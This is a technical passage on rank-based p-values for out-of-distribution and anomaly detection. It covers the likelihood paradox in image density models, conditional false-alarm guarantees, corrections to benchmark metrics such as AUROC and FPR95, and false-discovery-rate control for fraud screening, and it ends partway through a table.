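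A one-sided test gives such images large p-values. Song, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, measured this problem by AUROC, the probability that a random out-of-distribution image scores as more unusual than a random normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a PixelCNN++ (an improved PixelCNN) trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC on house numbers was 0.10, so the average p-value of a house number would be about 0.90.

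A high probability for a single image does not mean that images like it are common. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and each "image" is a record of 100 tosses. The most probable record is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular record with 60 heads. But there are so many different records with about 60 heads that nearly every real record is one of them. Information theorists call these records the typical set. A record of 100 heads would get a p-value of 1, although it is very strong evidence of a different coin.

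Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use a formula from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem that shows when this happens. Let P be the in-distribution data, Q the out-of-distribution data and M the model. Then

(average log-likelihood on P) − (average log-likelihood on Q) = KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P).

H is entropy, a measure of how varied the data are, and KL measures how badly the model fits them. On average, likelihood separates the two kinds of data correctly when the total is positive. The coin's model is perfect, so KL(P‖M) is 0. The run of heads has no variety, so H(Q) is also 0. KL(Q‖M) is 73.7 bits and H(P) is 97.1 bits, so the total is −23.4 bits, which corresponds to the same factor of 11 million. Even a perfect model can therefore assign higher likelihoods to simple images, such as house numbers, than to varied ones.

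Song, Song and Ermon attribute the problem to real models' poor fit to the data. In their example, half the data lie near −1 and half near +1, but the model is a single bell curve that peaks at 0, where there are no data. Researchers still disagree about how much each cause contributes, but the coin example shows that a better model would not necessarily solve the problem.

### Looking in both directions

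A detector can flag images that are too probable as well as those that are too improbable. Song, Song and Ermon tested the score |T − N/2|, which is large when the new image ranks near either end. To get a valid p-value, an operator can compute the rank p-value in each direction and double the smaller one. Under the null hypothesis, each p-value is at most α/2 with probability at most α/2, so the doubled value is at most α with probability at most α. Doubling raises the smallest possible p-value to 2/(n + 1), so a test at the 5% level needs at least 39 reference images instead of the 19 needed for a one-sided test.

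Their AUROC figures for the PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 show what the second direction gains and costs:

| Out-of-distribution images | Likelihood, one-sided | Rank, two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Rotated CIFAR-10 images | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| LSUN | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| ImageNet | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The two-sided score is much better on house numbers but worse on rotated images and on LSUN, another photograph collection, where the one-sided test already checked the correct tail. On ImageNet, a large and varied set of photographs, neither score does better than chance because the likelihoods overlap.

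Song, Song and Ermon's own method scores each image together with a batch of others and measures how much its likelihood changes as more of the batch comes from the test data. This raised the AUROC to 0.99 on house numbers and 0.89 on ImageNet. But the method needs many test images from the same source. When test images made up at most 15% of the batch, the AUROC fell to 0.76 and 0.62.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, measure the distance in likelihood instead of rank. Their score for a single image is

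|−log p(x) − H|,

where H is the average of −log p over the training images. An image is unusual if its likelihood is far from average in either direction. They set the threshold with held-out images, specifically because the model overfits its training set. Once H is fixed, ranking this score among held-out images gives an ordinary one-sided rank p-value, with no need for doubling.

Most of the experiments used small batches of images, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten. The actual false-alarm rate was between 0% and 2% for Glow, but between 3% and 5% for the PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder.

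In other cases, no test based on likelihood alone could work. A PixelCNN trained on pictures of clothing gave NotMNIST, a set of images of letters, almost the same distribution of likelihoods as the clothing, and the test flagged only 1% of NotMNIST batches of 25. When Glow was trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles were closer to the average likelihood than new faces were, so no threshold could flag the CIFAR-10 images without also flagging the faces.

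*Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) also computes p-values for the typicality score from images the model did not train on. This fixes the problem with PixelDefend's reference set, but the formula is b/n, so a p-value can still be zero.

### Inputs chosen by an attacker

The one-sided test fails on images of house numbers, which were not designed to fool it. An attacker can deliberately look for its weaknesses, and Uesato and colleagues found that an attacker who knows about the detector can defeat it.

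A valid test can still have little power, and an attacker can choose which inputs to submit. Converting the score to a p-value adds no protection, because it leaves the images in the same order. The 99.7% detection rate therefore applies only to attackers who ignore the detector.

### Likelihood-based detection in 2025 and 2026

Newer density models have the same weakness. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained models by flow matching, a recent method that learns to turn random noise into images. The AUROC of likelihood for CIFAR-10 against house numbers was 0.105, almost the same as the 0.10 from 2019. The 150 images ranked most unusual by likelihood were all normal CIFAR-10 images.

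Their tests on deliberately damaged CIFAR-10 images help explain why PixelDefend's detector worked as well as it did. Likelihood had an AUROC of 1.00 for four kinds of added noise, but 0.20 for Gaussian blur and 0.19 for altered contrast. Noise makes each pixel harder to predict from its neighbours, which lowers the likelihood, while blur makes each pixel easier to predict, which raises it. Song and colleagues most easily detected the attacks that added the most noise-like change.

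Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that likelihood is the best possible score if out-of-distribution inputs are uniformly distributed. For pixels, that would mean every possible image is equally likely, so nearly all out-of-distribution images would look like static. They also trained a density model on a classifier's internal features to test whether likelihood's failures are specific to pixels.

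Kim and Yoon still use the likelihood, but they first add random noise to each test image, with more noise for images that are less similar to stored normal ones. A separate pretrained network measures the similarity. This corrected the ordering of likelihoods across ten pairs of datasets. But it worked about as well when the density model received only the noise, without the image. In that version, the score depends on the image only through the similarity measure, so the method's success is weak evidence that likelihood itself is useful.

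*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists five earlier corrections to likelihood, typicality among them, and points out that all of them rely on one or a few numbers derived from it. Bomatter and colleagues use a different part of the model's output. They run the model backwards to turn an image into noise. For a normal image, the resulting 3,072 values should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Their method, SITN, measures how far the values depart from a normal distribution and how strongly they are correlated, and it scores the image by whichever departure is more unusual. The AUROC figures are:

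| Trained on | Tested on | Likelihood | Typicality | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.910 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.986 |

SITN is the best of the three in every row, although its 0.671 for faces is still poor. SITN tends to flag normal images with large plain backgrounds, because the model does not turn these into proper noise.

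Likelihood and typicality are still used as baselines. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a benchmark on brain recordings, includes both, and computes the average for typicality from held-out recordings instead of training ones. Bomatter and colleagues found that this change made little difference to AUROC. On house numbers, the AUROC of typicality went from 0.790 to 0.803. But AUROC depends only on how the scores order the test images, so it cannot show whether the false-alarm rate at a chosen level is correct.

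For that, Bomatter and colleagues divide a held-out set of n images into two halves. They use one half to put the two measurements on a common scale and the other to set the threshold. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of these images, the false-alarm rate is at most

α + 4√(ln(4/δ)/n) + √(ln(2/δ)/n).

With 5,000 held-out images and both α and δ at 0.05, this bound is about 20%. The ranking argument gives a much lower figure for the same procedure. The second half did not influence the score, so its 2,500 images are exchangeable with a new normal one. The threshold rule omits the +1, which makes the false-alarm rate 126/2,501, or 5.04%, if there are no ties. The two figures are compatible because 5.04% is an average over all possible held-out sets, while 20% is a ceiling that holds for at least 95% of them.

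## Image-classifier benchmarks: how the false-alarm rate depends on the reference set drawn

A company that deploys an image classifier usually collects one reference set, calibrates its out-of-distribution detector once and then runs it on every new image. Suppose the company has 99 reference images, tests at α = 0.01 and receives 10,000 normal images a month. The rank p-value guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 1% on average over the reference sets the company might have drawn, so the company expects about 100 false alarms a month. If the highest score in its own set happens to be low, it may instead get about 250 every month, because it keeps using the same reference set.

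A marginal guarantee averages over the draw of the reference set. A conditional guarantee holds for the reference set in hand, with a stated probability over how it was drawn. Bates and colleagues point out that a marginal guarantee describes the method's average performance across many researchers with different data, which may not satisfy any one of them.

### The false-alarm rate of a single reference set

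If the reference examples are independent and the scores continuous, the false-alarm rate of a randomly drawn reference set has a known distribution.

The tail probability of a normal image is the chance that a fresh normal image would score at least as high. As in Phipson and Smyth's derivation, this probability is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the n reference images give n independent uniform numbers. We write them in increasing order as U₁, U₂, …, Uₙ, so U₁ belongs to the reference image with the highest score.

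Let ℓ = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋. The test flags a new image when at most ℓ − 1 reference scores are at least as high as its own, which means that the image scores above the ℓth highest reference score. A normal image does this with probability U_ℓ, by the definition of tail probability, so the false-alarm rate for this reference set is exactly U_ℓ.

U_ℓ exceeds a value x when at most ℓ − 1 of the n uniform numbers are below x. Each is below x with probability x, so

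P(rate > x) = Σ (n choose j) x^j (1 − x)^(n − j), summed over j = 0, …, ℓ − 1.

Differentiating this sum cancels all but one term and gives the density

n!/((ℓ − 1)! (n − ℓ)!) × x^(ℓ − 1) (1 − x)^(n − ℓ),

which is the Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution. Its mean is ℓ/(n + 1), the marginal false-alarm rate from the ranking argument. Bates and colleagues credit the result to earlier work by Vovk. If scores can tie, the rate is the same or lower.

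For the company with 99 images, ℓ is 1 and the sum has a single term, (1 − x)^99. The mean rate is 1%, but the chance that the true rate exceeds 2% is 0.98^99, or about 13.5%, and the chance that it exceeds 3% is about 5%. While 63% of reference sets give a rate below 1%, a minority with much higher rates raises the average.

The spread shrinks as the reference set grows. At α = 0.01:

| Reference images | Mean rate | Middle 90% of reference sets | Chance of a rate above 2% |
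|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | 0.05% to 2.98% | 13.5% |
| 999 | 1% | 0.54% to 1.57% | 0.5% |
| 9,999 | 1% | 0.84% to 1.17% | negligible |
| 99,999 | 1% | 0.95% to 1.05% | negligible |

The standard deviation of the false-alarm rate is about √(α(1 − α)/n). Relative to α, this is roughly 1/√(nα) for small α, so the relative variation depends on nα, the number of reference images expected to lie beyond the threshold. Strict levels therefore need large reference sets. With 100 images and α = 0.1, the true rate exceeds 15% with probability 5.5%. With 1,600 images and α = 0.01, it exceeds 1.5% with probability 3.3%. The second set is sixteen times as large, but the risk of a rate more than 50% above the target is only a little smaller.

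The Beta distribution also gives a much lower upper bound on SITN's false-alarm rate than the 20% from Bomatter and colleagues. With the same 2,500 threshold images and 95% confidence, the bound is 5.8%.

### A stricter cutoff for one chosen level

An operator who has already chosen α can get a conditional guarantee by lowering the cutoff. Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, do this for image detectors. They choose the largest ℓ for which a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) variable is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk of drawing a reference set that gives a false-alarm rate above α.

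For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the rule gives ℓ = 2 with 100 reference images. The detector flags an image only if at most one reference image scores at least as high, and its average false-alarm rate is 2.0%. The average is 4.1% with 1,000 reference images and 4.7% with 10,000. These averages are below 5% because the rule keeps the false-alarm rate within 5% with 90% confidence over the draw of the reference set, which somewhat reduces the detector's power.

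At very strict levels, the rule may need more reference images before it can flag anything. A marginal test at α = 0.01 can work with 99, but the operator needs 230 to be 90% sure that the true false-alarm rate is at most 1%, because 230 is the smallest n for which 0.99^n is at most 0.1.

For their benchmark tables, Reehorst and Schniter set each threshold on the test images themselves rather than by this rule, so that the measured false-alarm rate is at most 5%. With 10,000 normal test images, the rate on new images would typically be between about 4.6% and 5.4%.

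### Correcting every p-value at once

A cutoff chosen for α = 0.05 gives no guarantee at α = 0.01. That is a problem if the operator wants to report p-values and let others choose the level, or to apply a multiple-testing procedure whose cutoff depends on the data. Bates and colleagues therefore construct p-values that are valid at all levels at once, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the reference set.

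They choose n increasing numbers c₁, …, cₙ so that the inequalities U₁ ≤ c₁, …, Uₙ ≤ cₙ all hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. They replace the rank p-value k/(n + 1) with c_k and leave a p-value of 1 unchanged.

For any level t below 1, let k be the largest rank with c_k ≤ t. If there is no such rank, the test flags nothing. Otherwise, the new p-value is at most t only if the new image scores above the kth highest reference score. A normal image does so with probability U_k. If the inequalities hold, U_k ≤ c_k ≤ t, so the false-alarm rate is at most t. The same inequalities cover every t, so the operator may choose t after seeing the data.

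This argument needs independent reference examples, whereas the marginal guarantee needs only exchangeable ones.

There are several ways to choose the c_k. The simplest uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart (DKWM) inequality, which limits how far an observed distribution can stray from the true one:

c_k = k/n + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), capped at 1.

This adds the same amount to every p-value. That amount is larger than necessary for small p-values, because the smallest of many uniform random numbers varies much less than the middle ones.

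The asymptotic version instead adds a multiple κ of the standard error at each rank:

c_k = k/n + κ √(k(n − k)/n³), capped at 1, where

κ = [2 ln ln n + ½ ln ln ln n − ½ ln π − ln(−ln(1 − δ))]/√(2 ln ln n).

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, κ is about 3. The formula is exact only in the limit of large n, so it gives no strict guarantee for a finite reference set.

The Simes version, named after a related inequality for combining tests, does give a finite-sample guarantee. With the setting that Bates and colleagues recommend, and for even n, it is

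c_k = 1 − [δ × (n/2)/n × (n/2 − 1)/(n − 1) × … × (n/2 − k + 2)/(n − k + 2)]^(2/n).

The product has k − 1 fractions, so for k = 1 the formula reduces to 1 − δ^(2/n). The Simes correction is small for small p-values in exchange for being large for large ones, where it seldom affects a decision.

The table below applies the three formulas to four rank p-values at n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1. The last column gives the marginal false-alarm rate of a test at the 5% level, which indicates how much power each formula loses.

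| Version | Smallest p-value | p = 0.025 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | Average false-alarm rate at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank p-value | 0.0010 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.50 | 5.0% |
| Simes | 0.0046 | 0.038 | 0.072 | 0.75 | 3.3% |
| Asymptotic | 0.0040 | 0.040 | 0.071 | 0.55 | 3.3% |
| DKWM | 0.0397 | 0.064 | 0.089 | 0.54 | 1.1% |

Under DKWM, an image that scores above all 1,000 reference images gets a p-value of about 0.04. Bates and colleagues write that this p-value is above 0.1, but their formula gives 0.0397. The DKWM version therefore cannot flag such an image at α = 0.01, although the Simes version can.

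The amount DKWM adds shrinks towards zero as the reference set grows, so its effect on a single test at a fixed level eventually disappears. The Simes correction remains conservative even in the limit, where a test at the 5% level has an average false-alarm rate of at most 3.75%.

The Monte Carlo version takes the smaller of the Simes and asymptotic values at each rank, then simulates many sets of n uniform numbers and adjusts κ until all the inequalities hold simultaneously with probability 1 − δ. The result is almost identical to Simes for the smallest p-values and close to the asymptotic version for larger ones. Above p = 0.5, where precision hardly matters for detection, the bound continues as a straight line. Bates and colleagues report that the simulation takes a few seconds for δ = 0.1 and n as large as 10,000.

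All four versions are more cautious than necessary for testing one image at one level. Reehorst and Schniter's cutoff had an average false-alarm rate of 4.1% at the same n, α and δ, compared with 3.3% for Simes. Simes has the lower rate because it must also be valid at all the other levels.

### What the correction does to benchmark results

Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, applied these ideas to the benchmarks for comparing detectors. They first checked the Beta result on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs with about 530,000 extra images. They split the extra images into 53 reference sets of 10,000 images each. For each set, they computed p-values for all the remaining images and recorded the share of p-values at or below 0.1.

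The 53 shares scattered around 10%, and a Beta distribution fitted to them had nearly the predicted parameters. The predicted standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points, so even with 10,000 reference images the true rate can easily be 9.5% or 10.5%. (The paper's printed formula for the p-value has its inequality reversed. It should count the reference scores at least as large as the new one.)

A typical benchmark trains a classifier on one dataset, then scores held-out images from that dataset and images from another. The held-out images serve as a finite reference set, so the reported false-alarm rates depend on which images it contains. Novello and colleagues correct two common metrics for this dependence.

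The first is FPR95, the false-alarm rate at the threshold that flags 95% of the out-of-distribution images. The corrected version replaces the measured rate with an upper bound from the Monte Carlo adjustment. This bound holds for all thresholds at once, but a bound for a single threshold would be enough, because the FPR95 threshold depends only on the out-of-distribution images, which are independent of the normal test images.

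The second is AUROC, which uses every threshold. For each out-of-distribution image, some share of the normal test images score at least as high. Ignoring ties, AUROC is 1 minus the average of these shares. The corrected version raises each share with the same adjustment before averaging.

Novello and colleagues recomputed both metrics for 18 detectors from OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark. The classifier was a ResNet18, a small standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) or ImageNet-200 (a 200-class version of ImageNet). OpenOOD divides the out-of-distribution datasets into "near" ones, which resemble the training images, and "far" ones, which differ more. With δ = 0.01, the detectors with the highest AUROC had these results, in per cent:

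| Training data | Out-of-distribution data | Best detector by AUROC | AUROC | Corrected AUROC | FPR95 | Corrected FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | KNN | 90.70 | 89.69 | 34.54 | 36.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | VIM | 93.14 | 92.25 | 25.77 | 27.65 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | MLS | 81.04 | 79.58 | 55.48 | 57.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | KNN | 82.32 | 80.93 | 54.04 | 56.27 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | TempScale | 83.66 | 82.21 | 55.03 | 57.50 |
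| ImageNet-200 | Far | ASH | 94.23 | 93.11 | 26.26 | 29.46 |

The 18 detectors include KNN, which scores an image by its distance to the nearest training image in the classifier's internal features. Across all 18, the correction lowered AUROC by 0.8 to 2.0 points and raised FPR95 by 1.1 to 3.2 points. With the less demanding δ = 0.05, AUROC fell by 0.6 to 1.6 points. The correction was much larger for some datasets in ADBench, an anomaly-detection benchmark with many small test sets.

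The best detector by AUROC stayed first in all six settings after the correction, but a few lower-ranked detectors with nearly equal results switched order. On the far datasets for CIFAR-100, the detector EBO scored 79.71 and ASH 79.70 before the correction, while afterwards EBO scored 78.19 and ASH 78.23.

This stability is unsurprising because the correction applies the same increasing function to every detector in a setting. Such a function cannot reverse the order of detectors by FPR95 on one pair of datasets. Detectors can still change places on AUROC, because AUROC averages the corrected values and the correction is larger for shares near one half than near zero. This is also why the detectors closest to guessing lost the most.

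Novello and colleagues note that a new method often claims the state of the art by a fraction of a point, which is less than the correction. On the near datasets for CIFAR-100, MLS leads TempScale by only 0.06 points, while the correction lowers each score by about 1.5. The lead could still be real, because both detectors scored the same test images and an unlucky test set would probably lower both scores. To judge the lead, a researcher would have to compare the two detectors image by image and estimate the uncertainty of the difference.

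The correction is also larger than AUROC alone requires. The choice of normal test images gives the AUROC, A, a standard error of at most √(A(1 − A)/n). For KNN's 90.70% and a test set of 10,000, this is about 0.3 points, so a 99% confidence bound for AUROC alone would lower it by at most 0.7 points, compared with 1.0 in the table. An ordinary confidence interval is enough for a leaderboard, but the wider margin makes sense for a safety certifier who has not yet chosen a threshold and needs the whole detection curve to be conservative.

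Both corrected metrics adjust only the false-alarm rate. They don't account for the out-of-distribution images also being a finite sample, one that often poorly represents the unusual inputs a deployed system will encounter.

### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

OpenOOD's usual metrics, AUROC and FPR95, remain common. *STOOD-X methodology* (2025) reports both using OpenOOD's software and calls AUROC the standard metric of its leaderboard. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical-imaging benchmarks, takes both from OpenOOD and adds other metrics for unbalanced data.

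*DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) uses cross-validation to repeat the evaluation on different splits of the data, so that a comparison between detectors depends less on any one split. The framework does not give an operator a bound on the false-alarm rate for the one reference set that a deployed detector will use.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection to the scores themselves. In *Position*, they argue that detectors based on a classifier's confidence or internal features measure the wrong thing, because the classifier was trained only to tell the known classes apart. If they are right, such detectors could miss many unusual images, and no correction to the p-values would fix this.

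Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, study systems that draw a box around each object in a picture and name the object. They make the guarantee conditional instead on the box's size and whether it touches the edge of the picture, because a normal object's score depends on both. They sort boxes into groups by these two properties and rank each new box only against reference boxes from its own group.

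They compared this with a single reference set for all boxes, at the 5% level. On PASCAL-VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, the single set gave false-alarm rates from 0.05% to 20.1% across the groups. On BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes, the range was 0% to 36.6%. Sorting by both size and edge contact narrowed the ranges to 0.8–7.4% on PASCAL-VOC and 2.6–5.3% on BDD100K. Sorting by size alone still left one BDD100K group with a rate of 36.2%.

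A larger reference set would not have solved this problem, because with a single set the overall false-alarm rate can be exactly 5% while small boxes get far more than their share of the false alarms. Ranking within groups can also improve detection because, unlike the adjustments of Bates and colleagues, it changes the order of the boxes. On PASCAL-VOC, AUROC rose from 74.2% to 91.8%.

The rates within groups are still not exactly 5%, partly because Lee and colleagues took their reference boxes from the detector's own training images. PixelDefend had the same weakness. Lee and colleagues measured its effect and estimated that, for nominal levels up to 10%, the false-alarm rate in any group exceeded the nominal level by at most 5.2 percentage points. With a single reference set, the rate in the worst group of each experiment exceeded it by 21 to 49 points.

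The out-of-distribution sample also adds uncertainty in Lee and colleagues' benchmark. Their FPR95 is the share of unknown objects missed when the detector accepts 95% of normal ones, which differs from the FPR95 in Novello and colleagues' tables. For PASCAL-VOC against unknown objects from MS-COCO, another photograph collection, their method misses 44.2%. That figure is based on 1,216 boxes, so its standard error from those boxes alone is about 1.4 percentage points, even if they are independent.

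The guarantee within each group is still marginal because it averages over the draw of that group's reference boxes. Dividing the reference set also makes each group's false-alarm rate more variable. At the 5% level, the rate has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points with a single set of 1,000 independent boxes. If the set is split evenly into eight groups of 125, the standard deviation within a group rises to 1.9 points. An operator who wants a guarantee that holds both within each group and for the particular reference set drawn can apply the adjustments of Bates and colleagues within each group, but needs enough reference boxes in every group.

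## Fraud detection: testing thousands of records against one reference set

A bank that screens card payments tests thousands of records at a time but has staff to investigate only a few. It needs to know what share of the payments it flags are fraudulent, which the false-alarm rate does not measure. Suppose 100 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, and a test at α = 0.05 catches 80% of the fraud. The bank flags 80 fraudulent payments and 495 normal ones (5% of 9,900). Only 80 of the 575 flagged payments, about 14%, are fraudulent, even though every p-value is valid.

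A lower α would help, but the right value depends on how common fraud is and how well the score separates fraud from normal records, and the bank knows neither. The Bonferroni correction would set the cutoff at 0.05/10,000, which keeps false flags rare but misses most fraud. Many analysts instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of normal records among those flagged (counted as zero if there are no flags). At a false discovery rate of 10%, about one investigation in ten is wasted on average.

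### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Benjamini and Hochberg proposed a procedure in 1995 that chooses the cutoff from the p-values themselves. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most kα/m, and flags the k records with the smallest p-values. Here it is for ten payments at α = 0.1:

| k | kth smallest p-value | kα/m | At or below? |
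|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.03 | yes |
| 4 | 0.042 | 0.04 | no |
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.05 | yes |
| 6 | 0.130 | 0.06 | no |
| 7 | 0.290 | 0.07 | no |
| 8 | 0.480 | 0.08 | no |
| 9 | 0.650 | 0.09 | no |
| 10 | 0.910 | 0.10 | no |

The largest k with a "yes" is 5, so the bank flags five payments. These include the fourth, although its p-value is above the value in its own row. Bonferroni, which uses a cutoff of 0.01 for every payment, flags two.

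If the bank flags every record with p ≤ t, it should expect at most mt false alarms. Dividing mt by the number of flags estimates the share that are false. With five flags at t = 0.046, the estimate is 0.46/5, or 9.2%. The procedure uses the largest t that keeps this estimate within α.

The cutoff therefore adapts to the data. If the bank's score still caught 60 of the 100 frauds at very strict cutoffs, the procedure at α = 0.1 would set the cutoff near t = 0.0007. The bank would flag about 67 payments, about seven of them wrongly.

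### How a shared reference set links the p-values

Benjamini and Hochberg's original proof assumes independent p-values, but the bank compares every payment with the same reference set, which makes its p-values dependent. If the reference scores happen to be low, all the new payments look more unusual than they should.

Without ties, the p-values of two normal payments have correlation 1/(n + 2). The payments and the n reference examples have n + 2 scores in total, and all orderings of these scores are equally likely. Both p-values equal j/(n + 1) when the payments take two particular neighbouring ranks, in either order, which has probability 2/((n + 1)(n + 2)). Any particular pair of different p-values requires one specific assignment of ranks, which has probability 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). We would get the same probabilities if the second p-value were a copy of the first with probability 1/(n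 + 2), and otherwise an independent draw from the same grid, so the correlation is 1/(n + 2). Bates and colleagues prove that it has this value for any transformation of the p-values, such as their logarithms.

With 19 reference examples, the chance that two normal payments both get p = 0.05 is 1 in 210, compared with 1 in 400 for independent tests.

With more payments, the p-values cluster. The n reference scores divide the number line into n + 1 intervals, and the score of each new normal payment falls into an interval with probability proportional to one plus the number of new scores already in it.

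The bank could avoid the dependence by giving each payment its own reference set, but this would be wasteful. *Conformal novelty detection for replicate point patterns with FDR or FWER control* (Biscio, Mazoyer and Vejling, 2025) compared the two designs for Monte Carlo tests of spatial patterns, such as the positions of sweat glands in skin. For the same total number of simulations, the shared reference set gave substantially more power because it allows smaller p-values. If ten tests use 100 simulations each, no p-value can be below 1/101, but if they share all 1,000, p-values can be as low as 1/1,001.

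### Fisher's test fails

Sometimes the question is whether a batch contains any fraud at all. Fisher's combination test answers it by adding up the evidence from all m p-values:

T = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_m).

If the p-values are independent and uniform, T has a chi-square distribution with 2m degrees of freedom, so its mean is 2m and its variance is 4m. The test rejects when T is in the top 5% of that distribution.

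A correlation of 1/(n + 2) is tiny for any one pair, but a batch of m payments has m(m − 1)/2 pairs. They raise the variance of T to

4m × (1 + (m − 1)/(n + 2)),

which is about 4m(1 + m/n). With 1,000 reference examples and 3,000 payments, the variance is four times what Fisher's test assumes, and the standard deviation is twice as large. The critical value should lie 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, but it now lies only 0.82 above it. A normal variable exceeds that 20.5% of the time, so a nominal 5% test raises a false alarm on about one clean batch in five. As m/n grows, the rate approaches 50%.

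Those are averages over reference sets. When m = 3n, the worst tenth of reference sets have false-alarm rates of at least 71.7%, so a bank that keeps using one of those sets would reject most clean batches.

Bates and colleagues' correction for large samples leaves the mean at 2m and multiplies the distance from the mean to the critical value by √(1 + m/n), which is 2 in this example. This restores a 5% rate on average. By their formulas, keeping the rate at or below 5% for 90% of reference sets requires a factor of about 2.35 here.

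### Why Benjamini–Hochberg still works

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works despite this dependence because the dependence is positive. In 2001 Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the procedure controls the false discovery rate if the p-values as a whole tend to be larger whenever a normal record's p-value is larger. This condition is called positive regression dependence on a subset, or PRDS.

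Bates and colleagues prove that rank p-values have this property. If we pool one normal payment with the n reference examples and sort the n + 1 scores, the payment's rank is independent of the sorted values. If the payment has the kth highest score, the reference set consists of the other n values. For a given list, a larger k means that the payment has a larger p-value and that the value missing from the reference set is lower. The remaining reference scores are then at least as high, position by position, so the other payments' p-values stay the same or rise.

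To see how this controls the false discovery rate, let R be the number of flags and t_r = rα/m the cutoff when there are r of them. If a normal record i is among R flagged records, it adds 1/R to the share of false discoveries. Its expected contribution is

Σ (1/r) P(p_i ≤ t_r and R = r), summed over r = 1, …, m.

Validity gives P(p_i ≤ t_r) ≤ rα/m. The r cancels, so the contribution is at most

(α/m) Σ P(R = r | p_i ≤ t_r).

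If the condition were the same in every term, these probabilities would add up to at most 1. In fact the condition becomes looser as r grows. But a looser condition allows larger values of p_i, which by positive dependence go with larger p-values elsewhere and so with fewer flags. Hence P(R ≥ r + 1 | p_i ≤ t_r) is at least P(R ≥ r + 1 | p_i ≤ t_(r+1)), and each term in the sum is at most

P(R ≥ r | p_i ≤ t_r) − P(R ≥ r + 1 | p_i ≤ t_(r+1)).

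When we sum these differences over r, their terms cancel in pairs and leave at most 1. Each normal record therefore contributes at most α/m to the false discovery rate. If m₀ of the m records are normal, the false discovery rate is at most αm₀/m.

The proof assumes that the normal records are independent of each other and of the reference set, but the frauds may depend on one another, as payments by a single gang would. *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2022) relaxes this independence to exchangeability. It also shows that the false discovery rate is exactly αm₀/m when there are no ties and α(n + 1)/m is a whole number.

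Since m₀ is less than m when there are anomalies, the procedure is slightly too strict. Storey's correction estimates the proportion of normal records, m₀/m, from the large p-values, which come mostly from normal records:

π̂₀ = (1 + number of p-values above λ)/(m(1 − λ)).

It then runs the procedure at level α/π̂₀. If 449 of 1,000 p-values are above λ = 0.5, the estimate is 450/500 = 0.9, and the level rises from 0.1 to 0.111. With 1% fraud, the correction would make almost no difference.

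Positive dependence alone does not guarantee that Storey's version works, but Bates and colleagues prove that it does for rank p-values if λ is a multiple of 1/(n + 1). They bound the false discovery rate by

α(1 − λ)m₀ × E[1/(1 + A)],

where A is the number of other normal records with p-values of at least λ. They take the expectation in the worst case, when one normal record has the smallest possible p-value. The exact distribution of the reference scores shows that the expectation is at most 1/(m₀(1 − λ)), so everything except α cancels.

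If even one false alarm would be serious, for instance because the bank freezes accounts automatically, the bank can instead control the probability of at least one false alarm. Hochberg's procedure does this by replacing kα/m with α/(m − k + 1). Biscio and colleagues show that it is also valid for rank p-values that share a reference set. In the ten-payment example, it flags two.

### How many reference examples the bank needs

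To flag a single record out of m, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs a p-value of at most α/m. Since no rank p-value is below 1/(n + 1), it can find one isolated anomaly only if

n + 1 ≥ m/α.

With 1,000 payments and α = 0.1, the bank needs at least 9,999 reference examples to flag a lone fraud, no matter how strange the payment looks. Dropping the +1 would not help, for the reasons given in the genomics example.

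Anomalies that occur together need fewer reference examples because the cutoff rises with the number of flags. If M records all score above the whole reference set, the requirement falls to n + 1 ≥ m/(αM). For m = 1,000 and α = 0.1:

| Records flagged together | Cutoff | Reference examples needed |
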